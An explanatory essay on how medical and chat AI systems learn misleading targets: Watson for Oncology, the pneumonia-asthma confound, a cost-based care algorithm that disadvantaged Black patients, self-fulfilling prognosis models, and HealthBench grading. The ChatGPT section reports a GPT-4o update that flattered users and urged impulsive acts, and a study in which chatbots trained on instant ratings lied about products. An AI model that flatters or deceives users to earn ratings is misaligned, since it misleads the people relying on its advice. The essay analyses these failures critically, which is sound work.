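The Dutch test also suggests that Watson had too few training cases. Keikes and colleagues needed 190 patients to cover the main paths through a single decision, whether to give chemotherapy after colon surgery. Watson had 106 training cases for all of ovarian cancer. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and the breast cancer version had 270 attributes. Doctors don't need an example of every combination, because many attributes rarely matter, but a program can easily miss an exception that appears in none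 of its cases. In the error formula from the first section, the term for limited data would be about 2.4 times as large with 106 cases as with 635, if the two models were equally flexible. It is reasonable to guess that the shortage of cases affected Watson's advice, but no study measured whether it made more mistakes on the cancers with fewer cases.

If the one or two doctors who wrote the training cases held a mistaken belief, more cases from them would not have corrected it. Cases from other doctors might have, if those doctors disagreed. Nigam Shah of Stanford told STAT that customers thought they were getting the consensus of all of MSK when they were getting that of a small subset. One of the three specialists in the New Jersey study had previously worked at MSK, and she chose Watson's green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues. The difference could easily be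 due to chance (p = 0.1). Even a larger study of this kind could not show whether Watson had learned the preferences of a few trainers or habits that MSK's doctors shared.

Slow updating probably caused some errors as well. In one rectal cancer case in Bangkok, the panel rejected both treatments as out of date. But the panel met in 2019, and the patients had received treatment in 2017 and 2018, so the study's timing was part of the problem.

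The evidence against the invented patients themselves is the weakest. Jonathan Chen, also of Stanford, wanted evidence that they resembled real patients, and IBM could have checked this by comparing the two groups. If the hypothetical lung cancer patients rarely had severe bleeding, the program may never have learned that bleeding rules out bevacizumab. But an expert who thought of the danger could have written ten such cases in an afternoon. The program might have learned this less well from real records, because careful doctors would not have given the drug to bleeding patients, so there would have been few or no outcomes to learn from. The safest remedy would have been a fixed rule, copied from the drug's label, that blocked the recommendation.

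Norden's slides proposed two remedies. IBM could use more cases that reflected how MSK treated its patients, with statisticians setting the minimum number. Or it could base Watson's advice on standard guidelines, adapt them to each country and label MSK's own preferences separately. The second would have dealt with local habits and the small number of doctors, and shown users where MSK departed from common practice. Neither remedy would have shown whether patients lived longer. The slides separately suggested that Cota's data might add evidence from real patients.

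IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the previous year and had added national guidelines for several cancers. IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

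## Pneumonia deaths, health costs and ChatGPT ratings: recorded outcomes that misled

Watson for Oncology learned which treatments its trainers preferred, not whether patients lived or died. Training on real outcomes avoids that problem, but it can also teach a system something false. In the 1990s, models trained on the deaths of pneumonia patients learned that asthma made pneumonia less dangerous. An algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care instead learned to find patients whose care was expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The model had apparently learned to do this partly from their ratings.

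### Why asthma looked protective

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They had records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. They trained eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Each model used findings such as age, blood pressure and other illnesses to predict who would survive.

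The models did well on this test. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. More records of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the error rate of one model, a neural network, had almost stopped falling after about 3,000 training cases.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a wider project in which one method produced if-then rules that people could read. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that was keeping them alive.

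Here, effective treatment made a dangerous condition look harmless. This problem, called confounding by treatment, can also make a good drug look bad when doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients.

The accuracy test could not reveal the mistake because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma had also received intensive care. A model that rated them low-risk therefore scored better on the test than one that rated them high-risk.

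### What the records measured

Statisticians distinguish E[Y | X] from E[Y(t) | X], which are easy to confuse here. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its average is the death rate. X is what doctors know about the patient on arrival, and t is a treatment.

Ordinary training on patient records estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome among patients with features X under whatever treatment they happened to receive. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs E[Y(t) | X], the average outcome if every patient with features X received treatment t, where t is being sent home.

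In a made-up example, 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they go to intensive care, and 20% die if they do not. Among other patients, 10% die. If doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care, the records show a 5% death rate for them. A model trained on the records correctly predicts that rate and ranks these patients among the safest to send home. If doctors follow that ranking, 20% of the patients with asthma die, which is 150 more deaths per 1,000 such patients.

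The records would be misleading even if some patients with asthma had not received intensive care. If doctors had sent a random 90% of them to intensive care, the recorded death rate for patients with asthma would be 6.5%. If they had sent two thirds, the rate would be 10%, and asthma would appear to make no difference. Asthma would look dangerous only if more than a third had gone without intensive care.

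### How the error came to light

The rule-based model was less accurate than the neural networks, but doctors could read it. Logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each feature and converts the total to a probability, had an AUC of 0.77 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.86 for a neural network. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

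The researchers could have repaired the asthma error in the neural networks, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients. They were more worried about errors they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. This error would have been hard to find by inspecting the network that Cooper and colleagues trained, which had about 600 adjustable numbers. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but a person could find its weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

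Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed data on the same 14,199 patients with a newer type of model. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for some pairs of features, and people can view each score as a graph. At least on this problem, making the model readable did not make it less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a widely used method that is hard to interpret.

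The new model had learned the asthma pattern too. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns not noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may get care earlier and get more of it. They recommended investigating before changing the model.

### Outcomes seen only for the option chosen

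Every patient in the pneumonia records was in a hospital, so the records could not show how any of them would have fared at home. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where records contain the outcome only for the option someone chose. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid a loan.

To get around this, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That is reasonable for a healthy young adult who would take the same antibiotic tablets in either place, but it fails for patients whose risk is low because of the care they receive in the hospital.

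Selective labels can also make patients look sicker than they are. In another made-up example, 1,000 patients have identical charts, but 200 of them look frail to the doctor in a way the chart does not capture. Whether or not they are admitted, 10% of the frail patients and 2% of the others die. The doctor admits all 200 frail patients and 200 of the others. The death rate is 6% among the 400 admitted patients but 3.6% among all 1,000. A model trained on the admitted patients would overstate the risk for most people with that chart, and using it to decide admissions would put too many of them in the hospital.

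Cooper and colleagues planned to use another study's data, which covered both patients treated in hospital and patients treated at home. Those data would supply the missing outcomes, but doctors would still have chosen who went home, often for reasons that nobody wrote down.

### Cost in place of illness

Death was the right outcome to predict for pneumonia, but health systems looking for patients with complex needs had no equally obvious outcome to predict. Many American systems run programs that give these patients extra appointments and attention from nurses, and they use commercial algorithms to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

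In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

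The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only costs would have found little sign of bias.

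Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

Cost was a proxy for illness, and it understated illness more in Black patients than in white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. The researchers suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have ranked Black patients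 as healthier than they were.

The researchers then trained three algorithms on the same kind of data, changing only the target. They looked at who scored in the top 3% on each.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients' share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% |

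Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback if the program is meant to save money.

A separate simulation took the original algorithm's choices and replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation could use illnesses that doctors recorded during the year, whereas a working algorithm has to predict them.

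Doctors who reviewed individual patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%. The doctors could see details of each patient's care, but they chose from a list that the algorithm had already ordered by cost.

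The number of chronic illnesses is a better target than cost, but it is also a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the records may still understate how ill they are. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones the program helps most. To find the patients who benefit most, a health system would have to compare how each kind of patient fares with and without the program, which again means estimating E[Y(t) | X].

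### The ChatGPT update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, with a score that combines several reward signals. On April 24 and 25, 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, the company released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

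OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, the company said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click after a reply. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving users' ratings more weight can make training favor flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

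A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to advice, not the outcome of following it. A user who asks whether to quit a job and start a business may enjoy an encouraging answer and click the button within seconds. It may take a year to learn whether the advice was good, and by then the thumbs-up is already in the training data.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the responses of users given the update with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. But one of the measures was thumbs-up data, which had also helped to train the model, so the flattery introduced in training was likely to improve the test results.

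Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' judgment was a better guide than a much larger number of user reactions, but their warning was vague. None had explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

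It is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed to the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. The company did not report training a version of the update without the thumbs-up data, which would have tested its effect directly.

### Asking for ratings after the consequences

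Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did run a direct test in a much simpler setting. In their main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored the true value of each decision from −1 to 1. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1, and buying a more expensive suitable one scored less.

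The researchers first trained chatbots on ratings given immediately after each conversation by a larger language model playing the customer. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose but the true value of their decisions fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did.

Under the alternative method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the simulated customer gave a rating only after making a decision and learning how it turned out. For example, a customer who had bought a television for its 8K resolution might discover that the television lacked this feature. The chatbot trained this way responded that none of the televisions was suitable.

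A customer who rates advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating. To avoid this, RLHS uses a separate simulation of the consequences that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot cannot improve the simulated result of a purchase by lying about the product.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who received a shopping requirement and chose what to ask.

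| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so a company that compared them by those ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings were not significantly related to the value of their decisions.

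Shopping is an unusually easy subject for this method, because a list of features settles whether a television has 8K resolution. But to simulate the consequences of medical advice, a developer needs to know what the treatment does. A simulator trained on the pneumonia records might show patients with asthma recovering safely at home, and ratings based on those recoveries would reward advice to send such patients home. RLHS removes a chatbot's incentive to mislead the person rating it, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator. Liang and colleagues also caution that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

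### Predictions that make themselves true

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes that are later recorded. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and stops giving radiotherapy to the patients with the shortest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

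Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but only 20 of the second would survive without it. After the hospital starts using the model, the second group no longer gets radiotherapy, and 20 more patients die. The model's AUC still rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

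A successful model can look like a failure for the same reason. If doctors had responded to the predictions of poor outcomes with an extra treatment that raised survival in the second group from 40 to 55, the AUC would have fallen to 0.53. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Checking whether a model's predicted percentages match what happens also can't show whether the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the percentages are correct both before and after doctors start using the model, it has not changed any group's outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients it could not help. Incorrect percentages after deployment may mean that the model has done harm, that it has done good, or that something else has changed. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a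 hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The researchers' practical complaint applies more widely. They object that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused mostly on predictive performance.

Retraining on new records can strengthen a self-fulfilling prediction. In the radiotherapy example, a second model would learn that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumors survive. By contrast, if doctors sent patients with asthma home, many would die, and a retrained model would learn from those deaths that asthma was dangerous.

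*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might deny ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would be receiving it.

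The problem remains even if the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that acting on a prediction may change only how an outcome comes about. If doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient to die, the death appears to confirm their prediction, whether or not treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving such outcomes less weight in training. Doing so leaves less data to learn from and requires knowing which decisions the predictions influenced.

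### Randomization, causal methods and expert review

Randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital would have directly measured E[Y(t) | X], the expected outcome of each option for patients with given characteristics. Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home. They proposed randomizing the doctors instead, so that some could consult the model and others could not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the same design for any model that guides treatment.

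Such a trial tests the effect of using the model, including whether doctors follow its advice. It assumes that doctors without the model do not pick up that advice from colleagues who have it. It also needs more patients than a trial that randomizes individuals, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. If each doctor treats 20 patients and differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in results, it needs almost twice as many. A comparison between groups does not help if it measures the wrong result, as OpenAI's A/B test showed.

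Causal methods try to estimate E[Y(t) | X] from existing records. The simplest version compares patients who had the same recorded features but received different treatments. It assumes that the records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome, and that some patients of each kind received each treatment. In the made-up pneumonia example, suppose doctors kept a few patients with asthma out of intensive care because they looked well, and 8% of them died. The method would then estimate that patients with asthma have an 8% risk of death without intensive care, lower than the 10% for other patients. Their true risk is 20%. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, there would be no untreated patients with asthma to compare them with.

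More data cannot show whether the first assumption holds. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) notes that many causal explanations can fit the same data, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. It recommends calculating how much the conclusions would change if the assumptions were relaxed. Researchers could trust the reanalysis of the nurses' hormone records partly because they had a randomized trial to compare it with.

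Expert review caught the asthma rule, but such review requires a model that people can read and an expert who recognizes the mistake. Even then, the expert may know the direction of an error but not its size. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing models by hand, set the predicted risk for patients with asthma to the average and called the edit conservative because their true risk might be higher. In the made-up example, the same edit would raise their predicted death rate from 5% to about 10%, still only half the true risk without intensive care.

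An expert can also remove a true pattern from a model. Suppose that in 1988 a model trained on the records of heart attack survivors had learned that patients taking encainide or flecainide were more likely to die. A cardiologist could reasonably have attributed this to confounding, because doctors gave these drugs to patients with frequent extra heartbeats, who were already at higher risk, and set the drugs' weight to zero. In 1989, a randomized trial found that the drugs themselves increased the risk of death.

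## HealthBench: doctors' written criteria as the standard of truth

Most chatbot advice leaves no record of its outcome. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain may go to a hospital, recover at home or die, and OpenAI will rarely learn which. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The company relies heavily on doctors to judge the answers. In May 2025 it released HealthBench, a test in which doctors write the criteria for a good answer and a language model checks each answer against them.

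### How the test works

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medicine, describes the conversations as largely model-generated. People wrote others to expose models' weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. The test has 48,562 criteria, and a typical conversation has about 11.

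The weight of each criterion reflects how important physicians think it is, according to HLTH (2025). A criterion can be worth up to 10 points, or it can carry a penalty for something harmful. The score for a reply is

score = (points for criteria met − penalties) / total points available

In a made-up example, a user describes crushing chest pain. A reply earns 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and loses 8 for suggesting a painkiller first. A plainly worded reply that suggests taking a painkiller first and calling an ambulance if the pain continues would score (10 + 4 − 8) / 20, or 30%. Points for good features can therefore offset the penalty for a dangerous one. *ClinConsensus* avoids this by setting a threshold that answers must reach.

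GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. No doctor reads the reply, so the test is cheap enough to run on every new model.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on questions from clinicians. It has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria, and covers advice on patient care, paperwork and medical research. Doctors wrote these conversations. About a third came from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses in the models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as they would otherwise have appeared. A newer model, GPT-5.4, grades the answers. The scoring adjusts for length, because a longer answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more things.

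### Scores of models and doctors

In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for its GPT-4o model and 59.8% for o3, but the original test no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran it on eight current models of very different ability, and the standard deviation of their scores was 4 points or less. The paper therefore dropped the original test from its ranking and kept HealthBench Professional.

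When OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff, and 48.1 on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. Newer models do better. *InclusionMed* gives scores for different kinds of expertise, which imply an overall score of between 62 and 65 for GPT-6 Astra, one of the two strongest models on this test. The table shows its results for three kinds of task.

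| Model | Assessment and diagnosis | Treatment planning | Patient communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.4 | 62.1 | 78.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.4 |

All ten models in this analysis scored lower on treatment planning than on diagnosis. They may be worse at planning treatment, but the treatment conversations may also be harder or have stricter criteria.

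Doctors scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, below GPT-5.4, although they answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. The gap does not show that GPT-5.4 practices medicine better than they do, because doctors seldom write long chat replies at work and lose points for leaving out things they thought too obvious to mention. GPT-5.4 also graded both the doctors' answers and its own.

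The grader probably does not explain the whole difference. OpenAI separately asked a panel of physicians to compare its models' answers with answers by other physicians. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated answers from the newest model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above the physicians' answers. Like the judges in the MYCIN study, the panel could say whether it approved of an answer but could not know whether the answer would have helped a patient. Finding out what patients do with an answer requires trials with live users.

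### Agreement is not accuracy

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading by asking doctors to judge some of the same replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed these 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors. Usually two doctors judged whether a reply met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, with a score of 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement.

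Few of the disagreements arose because some doctors were stricter than others, since the doctor's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and nearly all the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation left out relevant information or used ambiguous wording. Real uncertainty in the medical evidence made no difference. Fuller conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

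Graders that match doctors equally well can still give different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader, which had an agreement score of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the doctors themselves. This grader scored one OpenAI model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had, and 11.6 points higher on a subset of hard conversations. Part of the difference may come from how each team ran the model, but the gaps are as large as those between competing models.

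Kaul and Khurshid, who argue that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, object to using agreement at all. For one criterion, GPT-4.1 and two doctors each judged whether 5,105 replies were free of factual errors.

| GPT-4.1's judgment | Both doctors found no error | Doctors disagreed | Both doctors found an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Error | 221 | 208 | 205 |

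All three gave the same judgment on 3,380 replies, or 66.2%. If they were right about those and GPT-4.1 was wrong about every other reply, its accuracy would be 66.2% and the doctors' would be about 88%. If GPT-4.1 was right about every reply, the doctors' accuracy would be about 79%. The judgments in the table are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether GPT-4.1 or the doctors were closer to the truth.

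Both cases are extreme. If the doctors were right whenever they agreed with each other, and GPT-4.1 was right about half of the replies they disagreed on, its accuracy would be 78.5%. But it could be lower than 66.2%, because all three may have missed the same errors. When HealthBench came out, Girish Nadkarni of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai raised a related concern, that AI grading "may hide errors shared by both model and grader" (quoted in OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care*).

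Finding out would require checking the replies against something other than opinion. A reference book would be enough to check a drug's usual dose, but a claim about which drug saves more lives would have to be checked against a trial or a careful comparison of patients' outcomes.

### Criteria as a training reward

Developers can also use criteria like these to score answers in reinforcement learning. This suits medical advice, where a question may have many good answers rather than a single one to copy. It also gives partial credit, so a model still learns from an answer that recommends an ambulance but doesn't ask about other symptoms.

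*ClinAlign* (2026) compared sources of criteria for training. Training with criteria that a model had drafted raised scores on two HealthBench measures by 16.0 and 6.3 points. After doctors revised the criteria, the gains were 17.7 and 10.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the doctors' revisions. But HealthBench also uses doctors' criteria, so both sets of gains show that the model got better at writing what doctors look for. Studies of Watson for Oncology had a similar weakness when they measured improvement by Watson's own color labels.

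OpenAI has the material to do this on a very large scale. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into criteria. OpenAI says it uses these criteria to measure its models and does not mention using them as rewards.

Grading mistakes matter more in training than in testing because they can change what the model tells patients. In the 5,105 judgments, both doctors found a factual error in 451 replies, and GPT-4.1 passed 246 of them, or 55%. It passed 93% of the replies in which neither doctor found an error. If the doctors were right, training with this grader would reward a model for avoiding such errors, but much less than it should. Newer graders may be stricter, but even a perfect one would reward a treatment that does not work if doctors had awarded points for it.

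### What doctors supply when they write criteria

In principle, a doctor's criterion can include knowledge that no document contains. A cardiologist who has treated thousands of patients may know which side effects make them stop taking a drug, or when a standard treatment tends to fail. Kaul and Khurshid suspected that doctors grading abstract cases mostly repeat official guidance instead. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to search for a passage supporting each criterion in HealthBench Professional, and checked the results by hand.

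| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A guideline or similar document supports it | 881 |
| The document does not mention it | 67 |
| The document contradicts it | 28 |
| The document says that evidence or agreement is lacking | 9 |
| Not about clinical facts or decisions | 150 |

Excluding the last row, documents supported 89% of the criteria, which Kaul and Khurshid lowered to 86% to allow for mistakes. They compared this with large studies, which typically find that actual care follows guidelines 55% to 60% of the time. An American study published in 2003 found 55%, and an Australian one published in 2012 found 57%. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that what clinicians write for a benchmark may differ from what they do.

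The two percentages are hard to compare because the 86% is the share of doctors' criteria that a guideline supports, while the 55% to 60% is the share of recommended care that patients receive. Suppose a guideline lists ten steps, and a doctor carries out six of them and nothing else. The doctor has delivered 60% of the recommended care, but the guideline supports 100% of what the doctor did. So the gap could exist even if doctors wrote down exactly what they do.

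A matching passage also doesn't show where a criterion came from. A doctor who has seen several patients bleed on a combination of drugs might write a warning about it from experience, even if a guideline contains the same warning.

*GAPS* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint about the original HealthBench, that its criteria have no formal link to medical evidence and no stated reason for their weights. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tries to supply such links by connecting each medical criterion to a passage in one of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and other vetted documents. It ranks evidence-based guidelines above professional consensus and textbooks. These links would not satisfy Kaul and Khurshid, who want models to help write guidelines as well as apply them.

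They use a published case to show what guidelines can miss. An 87-year-old woman was taking diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the feet swell. The furosemide she took for the swelling worsened her low potassium. Doctors call the use of one drug to treat another's side effects a prescribing cascade. Her heart had also begun to pump more weakly, and she often missed her medication. Her physician replaced the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her pill regimen, and both the heart condition and the swelling improved.

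OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, did not recognize the cascade. It recommended more furosemide and several additional drugs, which it called guideline-directed advice. ChatGPT for Clinicians also missed the cascade, but its answer was better than Kaul and Khurshid's summary suggests. It advised stopping diltiazem because the drug can harm a weak heart, and stopping it would also have removed a cause of the swelling.

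Criteria based only on the guidelines could penalize the plan that worked. Suppose a rubric gave 7 points for stopping diltiazem, 8 for adding the newer heart failure drugs and 5 for increasing the furosemide. The physician's plan would score 35%, and a model trained on that rubric would learn to avoid it. However, one recovery does not prove the plan was the best. Large trials have found that the newer drugs reduce deaths and hospital stays in people with weak hearts. It is hard to tell from those trials whether two more pills would help an 87-year-old who already misses some of her doses.

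### What clinicians write and what they do

Researchers have more directly compared clinicians' answers on paper with their behavior. They give clinicians a vignette, a short written patient case, and also send them trained actors who pretend to have the same problem. The clinicians have agreed to take part but don't know which patients are actors.

John Peabody and colleagues published the first of two such studies in 2000. Twenty doctors at two American outpatient clinics each saw eight actors, for a total of 160 visits. The doctors also answered vignettes that matched the actors' cases, and the researchers examined the notes from the visits. They scored the visits, the vignettes and the notes against the same list of things a good doctor should do. The second study, in 2004, covered 116 doctors at four clinics.

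| How the researchers measured care | 2000 study | 2004 study |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by actors | 76% | 73% |
| Vignettes | 71% | 68% |
| Doctors' notes | 66% | 63% |

These doctors did slightly more with the actors than they wrote in their vignette answers. Knowing that an actor might come could have made them more careful, but there is no sign here that vignettes exaggerate the care doctors give. Their notes left out about a tenth of the listed steps that the actors had observed. This affects the comparison with HealthBench Professional because the studies behind the 55–60% figure relied heavily on medical records, and some of the care they counted as missing may have been given but not written down.

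In 2015 Manoj Mohanan and colleagues reported very different results from a study of 340 health care practitioners in rural Bihar, India, most of whom had no formal medical training. The practitioners answered vignettes about children with diarrhea or pneumonia, and actors visited them with the same complaints. In the diarrhea vignette, 20.9% of practitioners prescribed something potentially harmful, compared with 71.9% when actors presented the case.

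The gap between these studies may reflect training, since Peabody's doctors were staff or trainees at American medical centers. It may also reflect pressure from patients, since a practitioner in Bihar whose income depends on satisfied customers has a reason to hand out medicine that is absent when answering a written case. We can't test either explanation by comparing the two studies, because they differ in almost every other respect too.

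The practitioners in the Indian study showed better judgment in the vignettes than with patients. The vignettes would therefore make care in Bihar seem much safer than it was, but the written answers would be better training data for AI than the actual prescriptions. A model that copied the written answers would recommend potentially harmful treatment for about one child in five, compared with more than two in three for a model that copied the prescriptions.

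Even so, the written answers would have been a poor standard. The right treatment for diarrhea is oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture of sugar and salts that replaces lost fluid. Only 3.5% of practitioners offered it in the vignette, and none offered it to the actors. A model trained on either source would almost never recommend it. Following up real patients would not have helped much, because there are no recoveries to learn from if nobody prescribes the salts. The evidence for the right treatment had to come from trials elsewhere.

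Kaul and Khurshid suggest a third possibility, that doctors' practice sometimes reflects better judgment than the written standard. They cite a 2022 study in which physicians' families followed guidelines less closely than other patients did. Doctors presumably want the best for their relatives, so some of these departures may be well informed. They may also be careless, since it is easy to skip a routine test for someone you see often. Researchers would need to know how the relatives fared to tell the difference.

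### Why so few tests use treatment outcomes

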